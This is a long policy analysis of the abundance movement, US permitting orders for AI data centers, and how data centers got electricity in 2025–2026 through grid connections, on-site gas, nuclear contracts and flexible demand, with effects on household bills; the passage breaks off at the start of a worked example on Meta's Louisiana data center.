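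The Abundance 2025 conference had a similar balance. Judging by the schedule, The New Republic found about as much programming on AI as on housing, and more on energy than on either. Klein, Thompson and Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, were the main attractions. The speakers included NVIDIA's director of infrastructure policy and Dean Ball, whom the magazine credits with writing the administration's AI Action Plan. (CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* names more senior officials, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, as its authors.) Ball later joined the Foundation for American Innovation, which had asked for Special Compute Zones. The movement was also growing. *Abundance of what?* (Lindsey, 2025) counted 15 organizations represented at the latest conference, while six had organized the first.

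A separate group, the Abundance Institute, went furthest in combining support for AI's energy supply with opposition to AI regulation. According to the Podbean summary of a podcast interview, its chief executive, Chris Koopman, said that years of permitting and outdated rules were the real bottlenecks for data centers. He recommended private grids and small nuclear reactors, and wanted each state to choose its own mix of fuels. He also defended open-source AI, models that anyone can download and modify. That position is hard to reconcile with the case for Special Compute Zones, because there is no point in guarding a model's weights if the developer gives them away.

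Koopman wanted states to be free to choose their power plants, but his institute did not want them to regulate AI. Kenny Stancil's *Why Big Oil and Big Tech Are Big Fans of Abundance* (The Sling, 2025) reports that after a Senate hearing in May 2025, the institute repeated its demands that Congress speed up energy permits and override state AI laws. That spring's Republican budget bill would have done both. The institute later encouraged the White House to try to override the state laws by executive order, according to The New Republic. Overriding them without a federal law to replace them would leave developers with few safety rules. This is the clearest example from 2025 of an abundance group working for the buildout and against rules on AI. It would count as crowding out only if the institute had once supported such rules and dropped them for the sake of energy. General opposition to regulation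 explains its position just as well.

Others in the movement disagreed about how much to say on AI. Kosloff, the WelcomeFest moderator, was also master of ceremonies at Abundance 2025. He later recalled that when someone asked for the movement's line on AI, he answered, "We want nothing to do with that." Austin Ahlman of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told him that this was "nowhere close to where the status quo is". Thompson, who is enthusiastic about AI, has also written about its disadvantages, and a new abundance magazine, *The Argument*, has published articles critical of AI. If the movement followed Kosloff's answer, it would neither promote data centers nor support safety rules.

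### The federal turn in July 2025

On July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, and Trump signed an executive order on permits for data centers. The plan's infrastructure section reads much like an abundance essay. It says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has expanded its grid, and that environmental permitting and other rules make it "almost impossible" to build for AI at the necessary speed. It recommends creating new categorical exclusions under NEPA, using federal land, and considering a nationwide wetlands permit for data centers that would not require builders to notify the Army Corps of Engineers first.

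The administration's plan for the grid calls for preventing power plants from closing early, sending more electricity along existing lines and finding ways for large customers to use less at critical hours. It would give priority for new connections to "dispatchable" plants, which operators can turn up on demand. The plan embraces geothermal, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion as new sources but does not mention wind or solar. Abundance writers had argued for years for faster permits as a way to build clean power, and the administration adopted many of their methods but left out the climate goal.

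Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), put part of this into effect. It covers AI data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, a threshold one-fiftieth of the size the Institute for Progress had in mind for its zones. It also covers the power plants, transmission lines, gas pipelines and chip factories that data centers depend on. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, or it protects national security. The secretaries of defense, the interior, commerce and energy can each approve others.

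The order gave agencies ten days to list existing NEPA exclusions that could help such projects, and told them to work on new ones. It called for a single review of how common construction work over the next decade would affect endangered species, so that each project would not have to start its own review from scratch. Agencies could also put projects on a public dashboard with schedules for faster reviews.

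A less conspicuous clause covers federal funding, which can bring a private project under NEPA. The order tells agencies to presume that funding less than half of a project's cost does not give the government enough control to require a review. This could matter a great deal for projects like the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line, where a lending agency led the review because it might finance a 9 percent share. Under the new presumption, a similar loan to a data center or its power line would not trigger NEPA, although a wetlands permit or a route through a wildlife refuge still could. The clause goes considerably further than the exclusions Fist and Datta had wanted, which would have let agencies release loan money in stages.

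Section 4 of the order revoked Biden's Order 14141 in one sentence. This removed its terms on energy, security and testing, along with several less prominent conditions printed in the Federal Register. Companies would have had to disclose their investors and exclude any that officials considered a security risk. They would also have had to take part in regular assessments of what their models meant for national security, offer the government access to those models at market rates or better, and plan to rent spare computing power to startups on fair terms.

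| Subject | Biden's Order 14141 | Trump's Order 14318 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects covered | Frontier AI data centers on federal land | AI data centers above 100 megawatts and related infrastructure, on any land |
| Electricity | New clean power, matched hour by hour | No clean-power requirement; lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment |
| Money | Companies pay for land, reviews and transmission | Possible loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
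| Security of models | Federal standards, including for weights | No requirement |
| Testing of models | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No requirement |
| Investors | Disclosure, and exclusion of risky ones | No requirement |

The wish to build faster explains only some of these changes. Using hour-by-hour clean power and American-made chips could delay a data center or raise its cost, but agreeing to let government scientists evaluate models would hardly have held up construction. The administration still revoked the whole order instead of amending it. Its officials were also suspicious of Biden's other AI policies. The Action Plan describes his 2023 order on AI safety as the forerunner of "an onerous regulatory regime".

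The administration gave some attention to frontier risk. The White House's official summary of *America's AI Action Plan* includes headings on biosecurity and on evaluating national-security risks in frontier models. The full plan proposes research on interpretability (finding out how models produce their answers) and on ways to control AI systems. It also wants agencies to help developers protect their work from hackers and disloyal employees. But these recommendations are separate from the support for construction, so a company can receive land, a loan and a quick permit without letting the government test anything. The plan also tells agencies to give less AI funding to states whose AI rules might make the money less effective.

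The two think tanks behind the zones wanted frontier developers to take on new duties in return for faster permits. The White House accepted the case for speed but left out the duties. Officials chose the buildout over safety terms in this case, and it is hard to blame that choice on abundance groups losing interest in frontier risk.

### Anthropic's request for faster permits

Anthropic, which regularly warns about the risks of frontier AI, published its infrastructure report in the same month. The company estimated that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. It expected to use a 2-gigawatt data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. With a handful of competitors needing the same, frontier training would take 20 to 25 gigawatts. Many forecasters expected inference (running finished models) to take at least as much, for a total of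 roughly 50.

Outside forecasts were similar. RAND had projected 117 gigawatts of AI demand worldwide by 2028, and the United States accounted for almost half of the world's data-center power use. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic cites Fist and Datta's forecast as one of its sources for 5-gigawatt training runs. Estimates had also risen sharply since 2023, when a leading forecast put worldwide AI demand in 2028 at only 14 to 19 gigawatts.

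Anthropic listed obstacles familiar to abundance writers. Permission to connect a power plant to the grid typically took four to six years, and new transmission lines took even longer. A large AI data center took up to two years to build, so one due to open in 2028 needed its approvals by 2026. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States.

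Anthropic's proposals were close to those of the Institute for Progress. It recommended building data centers on federal land, conducting a general environmental review in advance, and having Congress exempt AI data centers on federal sites from NEPA. For transmission, it proposed using little-known powers that let the Energy Department approve lines in place of state regulators. As a last resort, the president might use the Defense Production Act to make utilities connect a data center that was vital to national security. Anthropic acknowledged that this could be difficult "operationally, politically, or otherwise".

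Anthropic's report does not offer stronger security or outside testing in return. It proposes cybersecurity requirements for imported grid equipment, which might contain hidden ways in for foreign hackers, but no matching requirements for the data centers that would hold the country's most capable models. It also omits Biden's clean-power condition. Anthropic wanted companies to choose their own power sources, although it expected solar, batteries and geothermal to be among the cheapest for the next few years.

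A company that fears frontier AI could still have good reasons to ask for all this. Anthropic argues that democratic countries need the best models to keep their military advantages, and that delays at home would send data centers abroad. Someone who accepts that argument can see a permit as a kind of safety measure. But the same argument supports faster permits for a careless American developer, who would benefit just as much. Anthropic's safety proposals may appear in other documents, so their absence from this report doesn't mean the company had abandoned them. Still, an official who read only this report would learn what Anthropic wanted from the government but not what the government might ask in return.

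### Whether the agenda serves the AI industry

Critics on the left saw these developments as proof that the movement was working for AI companies, whether it meant to or not. The AI Now Institute called abundance "a very convenient tool for big AI" to justify its demand for energy. AI companies wanted public money, quick approvals and a lot of power, and a respected movement was already blaming regulation for shortages. AI Now thought abundance writers ought to be worried, since data centers take up renewable power that others could use. In their book, Klein and Thompson want to cut the country's reliance on fossil fuels from 60 percent in 2022 to almost nothing. But AI Now saw an "uneasy alliance" forming between the abundance movement and people who were using AI as a reason to burn more gas and coal.

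Stancil made the point about fuel more forcefully in The Sling, arguing that technology companies had given the gas industry a new excuse to expand. He reported that the pipeline company Energy Transfer had received requests to supply 70 new data centers, a 75 percent increase since Trump took office. The Open Markets Institute and the Revolving Door Project argued in a joint report that weakening environmental laws would serve the fossil-fuel and AI industries. These criticisms are not fully independent, since Stancil is a senior researcher at the Revolving Door Project and co-wrote the joint report.

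The argument about funding is more specific. Open Philanthropy, the foundation started by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, announced a $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund two months into Trump's second term. The New Republic attributes half of it to Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, who had also helped found progress studies. Arnold Ventures, another frequent funder, is funded by the energy trader John Arnold, who joined Meta's board to advise on power for data centers. The sponsors of Abundance 2025 included Chamber of Progress, a trade association whose backers include Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and OpenAI. The magazine estimates that "hundreds of millions of dollars" have gone to abundance organizations, but the Abundance and Growth Fund is the only contribution it gives a figure for.

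Some of these connections are much stronger than others. Technology fortunes fund many American foundations, and a payments company gains little from new gas turbines. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety work. Arnold's board seat at Meta and the trade association's sponsorship are more serious, because Meta and the association's members gain directly when data centers get power sooner.

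The New Republic also points to Cheri Bustos, a former Democratic congresswoman whose new group, Next American Era, began backing the movement in February 2026. Bustos had been a registered lobbyist for OpenAI and the software company Oracle. The article says Oracle spent more than $11 million on lobbying in 2025 and OpenAI almost $3 million, but these are the companies' total lobbying expenses and don't show what either paid Bustos.

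Alex Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, answered the charge of elite control at Abundance 2025. "Abundance is emergent," he said. "Abundance is bottom-up." He told the audience that they had found one another without being herded together, and he listed activists and organizers among them, as well as think tanks, officials, philanthropists and investors. The New Republic replied that grassroots movements are built by organizing a mass membership, and that Trembath had described a "grass-tops strategy", which starts with influential people. But people in a movement that starts this way can still be sincere. The timing is a better defense, since abundance writers were asking for quicker permits and more transmission well before AI companies needed them.

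If the companies had captured the movement, its organizations should avoid positions those companies dislike. The Abundance Institute fits that pattern. The Institute for Progress doesn't, because it wanted to impose security duties on developers, and neither does the Foundation for American Innovation, which wanted disclosure. Donors and sponsors can also influence a movement without changing anyone's opinion, by funding some subjects more than others. A think tank might still support safety rules but have fewer people working on them. Staff numbers and grants over several years would be better evidence of this than a conference schedule.

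## How data centers got power in 2025 and 2026

Abundance groups, Anthropic and the White House all wanted faster permits because they expected AI to need more electricity than the grid could soon deliver. Demand did grow quickly in 2025 and 2026, and some companies built gas plants beside their data centers to avoid waiting for the grid. But most of the gas plants developers announced have not been built yet, and permits are only one of the reasons.

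### How much electricity data centers will need

In its November 2026 World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that the world's data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, double the current level (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). The projection comes from a scenario based on governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). In April, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* had projected 950 terawatt-hours.

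The newest detailed forecast for the United States comes from the federally funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. They project 649 terawatt-hours in 2030 (with a range from 521 to 843), or 11.8 percent.

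Smith and colleagues at the laboratory base their forecast on market analysts' figures for the servers and AI chips that companies have bought and are likely to buy. From these they estimate how many machines will be running each year, assuming that an AI chip lasts five years. They multiply the number of each type by its average power draw, which depends on how heavily it is used, and then add a percentage for cooling and other overhead. The workload assumption affects the total more than the number of chips does. Cutting the chip forecast by 15 percent lowers the 2030 total by 71 terawatt-hours. Assuming that the servers that run finished models are busier and draw more power when idle raises it by 133 terawatt-hours.

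In early 2025, the IEA used a broadly similar method and projected only about 430 terawatt-hours for the United States in 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about chip shipments. Their figure is also hard to reconcile with the IEA's latest world total, because it would leave about 350 terawatt-hours for all other countries combined, which already use nearly 300.

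The American forecast of 649 terawatt-hours may be too high. Smith and colleagues count all the custom AI chips that Google and others design for themselves as installed in the United States, because market analysts don't know where companies install them. They also don't model shortages of grid power or equipment, which the IEA thinks make very fast growth before 2030 less likely. The forecast is therefore closer to what the expected chips would use if their owners could power them all.

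Forecasters have a poor record of predicting how much electricity computing will use. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in *Forbes* that computers and the internet would take half of the country's electricity within a decade. In 2007, the Environmental Protection Agency warned that data centers might use more than 100 terawatt-hours by 2011, but they used only 60 to 80 around 2017 because more efficient servers had offset most of the growth in computing. Forecasters then underestimated demand. In 2016, Berkeley Lab projected almost flat use through 2020, but in December 2024 it reported that data centers' demand had tripled in a decade.

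The same two forces make the current forecasts uncertain. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year, but that newer uses such as video and AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Analysts have cut their estimates of how many AI chips companies will install in 2030 by as much as half, but have raised their estimates of what companies will spend, because each chip is more powerful and more expensive. *Powering Intelligence 2026*, a report by the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute, gives a range for 2030 that is 60 percent higher than the institute's previous one.

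Even in the high forecasts, most of the growth in electricity use comes from other customers. Berkeley Lab estimates that data centers would account for a third of the increase between 2024 and 2030. Factories, electric cars and heating would need new power plants and transmission lines even if AI companies stopped building data centers, so the older abundance argument for transmission doesn't depend on the AI forecasts being right.

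### Waiting for a grid connection

A developer applies to the local utility or grid operator for permission to connect to the grid, called interconnection. Engineers model the grid's busiest hours with the project added and estimate the cost of replacing any equipment it would overload. If the developer decides to continue, the engineers design the physical connection and send a second estimate. If the developer accepts that too, both sides sign an agreement and the utility starts building.

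The median wait for power plants that went through these steps rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), an essay in Works in Progress, a magazine close to progress studies. Data centers join a separate but similar queue, so these figures are only a rough guide to their wait. As of October 2025, the data centers asking to connect to the main Texas grid had a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts, while the grid's record demand from all customers is 85.9 gigawatts.

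Much of that demand will never appear. Joining a queue costs little and operators take requests in order, so developers apply early, often before they have customers and sometimes in several places for one project. Developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force engineers to redo the studies for projects further back, because those studies assumed the withdrawn project would pay for certain upgrades. The upgrade bill for one 242-megawatt wind farm rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had begun operating.

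Grid operators have responded by asking for larger deposits and studying projects in groups, which spreads the cost of big upgrades. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a fast lane, because a developer with a real customer will pay more than a speculator. Texas lets power plants connect before the upgrades are finished if they agree to shut down when lines are full, and projects there move faster than on any other American grid.

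In 2026, federal regulators turned to the queue of data centers waiting to connect to the grid. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in October 2025 to write a rule for connecting customers of 20 megawatts or more, according to Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. On June 18, 2026, the commission instead ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their connection procedures. The orders cover customers above 50 megawatts that connect to high-voltage lines, according to Wilson and Li's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026). They set deadlines of 30 and 60 days, while the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, estimates that an ordinary rule would have taken two to five years.

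If the upgrades include a long-distance line, the wait can be a decade or more, as it was for Cardinal-Hickory Creek. A new line can serve many data centers and power plants, and it lets customers buy cheap power that existing lines can't carry. In 2023, full lines and similar inefficiencies cost American customers $11.5 billion. But a company planning to open a data center in 2028 can't rely on a line whose developer hasn't yet applied for the first permit, even with the help that the December 2026 law gives transmission.

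### Building a gas plant at the data center

On-site generation lets a data center open before the grid can supply it. A Virginia utility told Vantage Data Centers that it would have to wait many years for a connection. Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines and has run its data center there entirely on them since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Like many developers, it plans to connect to the grid later.

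A power plant for a 1-gigawatt data center costs about $5 billion, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from SemiAnalysis, which sells data on this market. Much of that money goes to spare equipment. S&P Global (2026) calculates that a single efficient gas plant would leave its data center without power for 175 hours a year because of breakdowns, or 788 hours including maintenance. The IEA expects owners to cover such outages by installing 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center needs. AI training also makes demand swing abruptly, because thousands of chips start and stop work together. At xAI's first Memphis data center, demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft, and the company had to install large batteries.

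The plant also needs an air permit, usually from a state agency applying federal rules. Regulators calculate how much of each pollutant the plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. Most simple gas plants that would emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant face a full federal review, with air-quality modeling and public comment. With good pollution controls, 250 megawatts of gas generation would emit about 241 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, so a gigawatt would emit almost four times the threshold.

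Developers try to avoid that review. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico divided its turbines between two plants and asked for legal caps on their emissions, one of them just 1.1 tons below the limit that would trigger the review. State officials thought such a narrow margin was unenforceable. After more than 7,000 public comments, the developer switched in April 2026 to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and emit much less nitrogen oxide. In August, the state's supreme court halted the new permit proceeding as well. xAI had an easier time in Mississippi, which is a few hundred meters from its second Memphis data center. It put the power plant there, and the state let "temporary" turbines run for up to a year without an air permit, then approved 41 permanent ones in March 2026.

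Gas supply can be a separate obstacle. Project Jupiter's pipeline was due in August 2026, but it had no approved route by then. A pipeline that stays within Texas mainly needs approval from one state commission, and some developers build their own. Holbrook and colleagues expect Texas to have more on-site generation than any other state, partly for this reason.

On-site gas emits a little more carbon dioxide than the average grid. By the Energy Information Administration's 2023 averages, a 1-gigawatt data center running at full power all year would cause about 3.2 million metric tons of carbon dioxide on grid electricity and 3.8 million on gas alone. Small engines and turbines emit more than the average gas plant for the same amount of electricity. The gap between on-site gas and the grid can grow over time, because the grid can get cleaner each year while a gas plant continues to burn gas.

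### Buying nuclear power

Several technology companies have contracted with nuclear plants that already run, which is the quickest way to get nuclear power. These contracts credit the company with steady, carbon-free electricity, but they don't add to the country's power supply unless they keep a plant from closing or pay for an expansion. Otherwise, other customers lose that electricity, and gas plants will often replace it.

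Restarting a closed reactor adds power. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had closed in 2019 because it was unprofitable. The owner, Constellation, planned to spend $1.6 billion to bring back about 835 megawatts by 2028. That is roughly $1.9 billion per gigawatt, well below the cost of an on-site gas plant. But few other closed reactors are intact enough to restart, and the main candidates are Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa.

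New reactors could supply far more, but not soon. The last two large ones, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost more than $30 billion and supply 2.2 gigawatts. Technology companies have put more hope in small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories. Conditional agreements between data-center operators and small-reactor projects grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026). These agreements commit the buyer only if the developer delivers, so the total is a better measure of interest than of construction.

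A reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build and another to operate, or a single license that covers both. Congress lowered the review fees for advanced reactors in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. In May 2025, Trump ordered the commission to write rules that would require a final decision on a new reactor within 18 months. Faster licensing would help, especially for copies of an approved design, but it would not have prevented most of the delays and extra costs at Vogtle, which occurred after the builders had their license.

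| Source for a 1-gigawatt data center | Time | Cost | Carbon dioxide a year at full power | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Often several years | $66 to $95 per megawatt-hour | About 3.2 million tons at the grid average | Studies and equipment upgrades |
| New transmission | About a decade | Usually shared among many customers | Depends on the plants it connects | Approval from every state on the route |
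| On-site gas | Months for some fuel cells, years for large turbines | About $5 billion to build; $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour | About 3.8 million tons, more with small engines | Equipment, air permits and pipelines |
| Restarted reactor | About four years, as planned at Three Mile Island | About $1.9 billion to restart | None at the plant | Very few suitable reactors |
| New reactor | Probably the 2030s for most projects | More than $13 billion at Vogtle's cost | None at the plant | Construction cost and experience |

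### Why developers pay for speed

The electricity prices in the table come from two analysts whose estimates of grid prices differ. Rabobank puts grid power at $90 to $95 per megawatt-hour and on-site power at $100 to $165. *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* (2026), by the energy data firm Modo Energy, uses $66 for the grid and $125 for on-site gas engines. Both find that on-site power costs more, almost twice as much in Modo's example.

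A 1-gigawatt data center running at full power uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. At Modo Energy's prices, on-site gas costs $59 more per megawatt-hour, or about $517 million more a year. To estimate what the owner would lose by waiting, Modo looked at cloud contracts disclosed by two data-center companies. IREN's deal with Microsoft brings in $9.7 million a year per megawatt, and four recent Nebius deals bring in $20 million to $25 million. At those rates, a gigawatt would earn between $9.7 billion and $25 billion a year. Even at the lowest rate, opening 20 days sooner would bring in enough to cover a year of the extra cost of gas.

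Revenue overstates the loss from a delay, since the owner of an idle data center avoids some expenses and may collect the income later. But even if the owner kept only a tenth of the revenue at IREN's rate, a year's delay would cost $970 million, nearly twice the extra price of gas. The argument is weakest if the owner needs the plant for only a year or two. Modo's price presumably spreads the cost of the engines over a longer period, and a $5 billion plant with no later use would cost about half a year's revenue at IREN's rate.

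AI companies have an even stronger incentive. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that selling access to models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, which would cover the cost of the power plant in less than three weeks. That is the AI developer's income, most of which never reaches the data center's owner. The estimate also comes from a firm that has long been enthusiastic about on-site gas. Cleanview, another data firm, estimates $10 billion to $12 billion, about a tenth as much.

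Faster power is therefore a valuable incentive for a government to offer in return for security, but a company that can install gas engines in Texas or Mississippi can get much of that benefit without any security conditions.

### Far more plans than plants

Developers had announced more than 150 gigawatts of on-site gas plants by November 2026, according to Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, but only about 5 gigawatts were operating and another 16 were under construction. Together, those made up about 14 percent of the total. The gap was similar in the spring, when the IEA found 47 gigawatts of American on-site gas projects (*Key questions on energy and AI*, 2026) and its satellite tracking suggested that work had begun on about a fifth of them.

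Holbrook and colleagues count only firm equipment orders because, they argue, announcements include many plans that aren't serious. Those orders came to 75 gigawatts by September 2026, with about 20 gigawatts ordered in the second quarter alone. Orders are better evidence than press releases of what companies will build, but they also overstate it. Some buyers have ordered turbines without having a site, hoping to resell their places in the queue. One such place sold for 16 percent above the original price, or 46 percent with all costs included.

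The IEA expects around 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Heatmap counts 21 gigawatts of such capacity running or under construction. Berkeley Lab's forecast implies that American data centers will draw an average of 74 gigawatts in 2030. Most of them will still depend on the grid.

On-site power may not be faster for the largest projects, and the IEA doubts that it is, given the shortage of turbines. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that sites in the Stargate program, which planned from the beginning to put power plants at its data centers, have taken longer and cost more than competitors' sites. The calculation above favors gas only if the gas plant opens before the grid connection would. That is more likely for a developer who can get engines or fuel cells, and who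 may well beat the grid by years, than for one who needs a large turbine and a new pipeline.

### Cutting use for a few hours a year

The cheapest way to supply more power may be to use existing capacity. Utilities build enough plants and lines to meet demand in the hottest and coldest hours of the year, and much of that capacity sits idle the rest of the time. If a data center could cut its use during those peak hours, the grid would need fewer new plants to serve it.

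In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much flexible demand the country's power systems could add. They took hourly demand for 22 systems that together serve about 95 percent of the country's peak load, added a constant new demand to each, and assumed that the new customers would cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the system's usual peak. If those customers gave up 0.25 percent of the electricity they could use in a year, the country could add 76 gigawatts of demand. It could add 98 gigawatts if they gave up 0.5 percent, and 126 gigawatts if they gave up 1 percent.

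A 0.25 percent cut equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, though the cuts would usually be partial and spread over about 85 hours. At the IREN and Nebius contract rates, a 1-gigawatt data center would lose between $24 million and $63 million in revenue from 22 hours of shutdown. That is a small fraction of the $517 million premium for on-site gas, and batteries or backup generators could reduce the loss further.

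The Duke estimate is an upper limit on how much new demand the grid can take. Norris and colleagues did not model whether power lines could carry the added electricity, and a data center in a crowded area may overload a local substation even when the region has plenty of power. They also assumed that grid operators could count on data centers to cut their power use. A cloud company that has promised customers near-constant service may run its diesel backup generators rather than stop work, which frees room on the grid but pollutes the neighborhood.

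Some data centers have agreed to be flexible about their power use. In August 2025, Google announced agreements with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce its machine-learning work when electricity demand is high. Holbrook and colleagues report that by May 2026, Texas regulators had approved two arrangements in which data centers share a site with existing power plants. On 30 minutes' notice, the data centers must cut their use or switch to backup power so that the plants can return their full output to the grid. These agreements fall far short of 76 gigawatts, and in 2026 the IEA was still urging grid operators to explore quicker connections for customers who accept interruptions.

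Flexible demand depends more on new contracts and connection rules than on changes to environmental law. A grid operator has to know which customers will really cut their power use and connect those customers sooner. Flexible demand therefore fits the abundance program's goal of more capable institutions.

### Which power sources abundance groups want

Klass and Appel want the movement to support only carbon-free power. In 2024 they could still point to the technology companies, which were among the country's largest buyers of renewable electricity. The rush for power has made their position harder to defend. The IEA outlook that Kitson describes projects that gas will supply around 60 percent of the electricity for large American data centers in 2030, and that emissions from data centers worldwide will rise by 70 percent.

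Works in Progress calls debates about the best power source "a distraction" and argues that a well-run market will produce the right mix once everyone can connect to the grid. In Texas, for example, a surge of solar power lowered midday electricity prices relative to evening prices, so investors built 8.6 gigawatts of batteries to store the midday power. The Institute for Progress takes a similar view in its plan for Special Compute Zones, which allows gas alongside nuclear and geothermal power.

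The Abundance Institute goes further and wants private grids, which would let companies generate power and sell it to large customers outside the utility system. A private grid avoids the public queue, and other customers should not have to pay for its equipment. But it gives up the main advantage of a large grid, which is that thousands of plants can cover for one another. That is why an isolated data center needs so much spare capacity, and why Works in Progress regards off-grid power as a temporary solution.

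A policy of accepting any power source will mostly lead to gas power for now. On-site gas costs less than solar panels with batteries, according to S&P Global, and an off-grid solar plant sized for average weather can run short during several cloudy days. EPRI also finds that gas dominates new supply under its reference policies, while companies' commitments to carbon-free energy shift investment toward cleaner plants and storage. Accepting any source will therefore raise emissions unless buyers insist on clean power or the government charges for carbon. This could change in the 2030s if new transmission lines let data centers use cheap wind and solar power that is now out of reach.

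### How much delay permitting reform can remove

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends organizing federal permitting policy around speed to power. That would be a good way to find out which approvals matter, and it would also show that many of the delays have little to do with federal permits.

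Equipment takes longest to get, and buyers wait two to three years for transformers and five for gas turbines, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, currentclimatedp's newsletter summary of the International Energy Agency's report. Labor is also scarce. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that data-center construction will be short 288,000 workers in 2027. Electricians are the largest group on these sites. Large gas plants also need boilermakers, and the United States has only 10,200 of them.

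Developers get permits, wait for equipment and build partly at the same time, so a faster permit helps only if the permit would have arrived last. Suppose a developer orders a turbine in 2026 for delivery in 2031 and needs a short gas pipeline that will take 19 months from federal application to opening, the schedule for one in Louisiana. Halving the pipeline's schedule would not open the data center any sooner, because the turbine would still arrive in 2031. If the developer instead had fuel cells ready to ship in 90 days, halving the pipeline's schedule could save most of a year.

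The permits that now stop projects are also mostly outside federal control. State agencies issue air permits, while cities, counties and states decide on building permits. Heatmap finds that refusals of building permits account for the vast majority of canceled data centers. Federal reform can do more for interstate gas pipelines, plants that affect wetlands, and the small number of data centers on federal land. For a typical data center due before 2030, it would probably save months at most, and often no time at all. Better interconnection rules and flexible demand could save more time over the same period.

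Over a longer period, permitting matters more. Equipment shortages tend to shrink when buyers pay high prices. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and the engine maker INNIO plans to increase production from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to around 10 by 2030. But paying more doesn't secure the right-of-way for a transmission line across several states. Once manufacturers catch up, transmission will be the slowest part of the system to expand, as it was before the AI boom, and permitting reform could save years there.

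## Electricity bills, local opposition and the abundance response

Most data centers will draw on the same grid as everyone else, so other customers have a stake in how utilities pay for the growth. By 2026, higher bills were among the main complaints against data centers, and cities and states had begun to halt projects. Abundance writers mostly replied that better pricing, not bans, would protect households.

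### How a data center changes other people's bills

A household's electricity bill covers the power it uses, the power plants kept available for peak times, and the lines that deliver the power. A new data center can raise the cost of all three, but it also helps pay for them.

Grid operators run the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive plant they need in a given hour sets the price for all of them. A data center that runs day and night brings costlier plants into use. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, simulates this hour by hour in 23 regional markets and estimates that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9 percent nationally by 2025, and by 15 percent in northern Virginia. About half of the extra money generators receive goes to plants that would have run anyway.

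PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, also holds capacity auctions, which pay plant owners to be available when demand peaks. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026), an essay against moratoria (temporary bans on approving or building data centers), reports that a recent auction added $6.3 billion to charges across 13 states and the District of Columbia. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consulting firm E3, attributes roughly half of an earlier jump in PJM's capacity price to growing demand, mostly from data centers, and the rest to plant retirements, supply constraints and market rules. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for that analysis. PJM buys capacity in advance based on forecasts, so customers can pay for capacity to serve data centers that don't exist yet. The research firm Rhodium Group finds that proposed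 data centers have already raised prices in PJM's region.

Data centers can also lower other customers' bills by spreading the fixed cost of lines and substations over more electricity sales, but only if regulators pass on the savings. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, warns that some utilities try to lock in higher rates by combining up-to-date costs with old, lower sales figures.

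### One grid upgrade and who pays for it

Meta's planned data center in Louisiana needs about 2.2 gigawatts of power and $3 billion of new gas plants, lines and other infrastructure, according to Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025). The simple example below combines these two figures with hypothetical ones.

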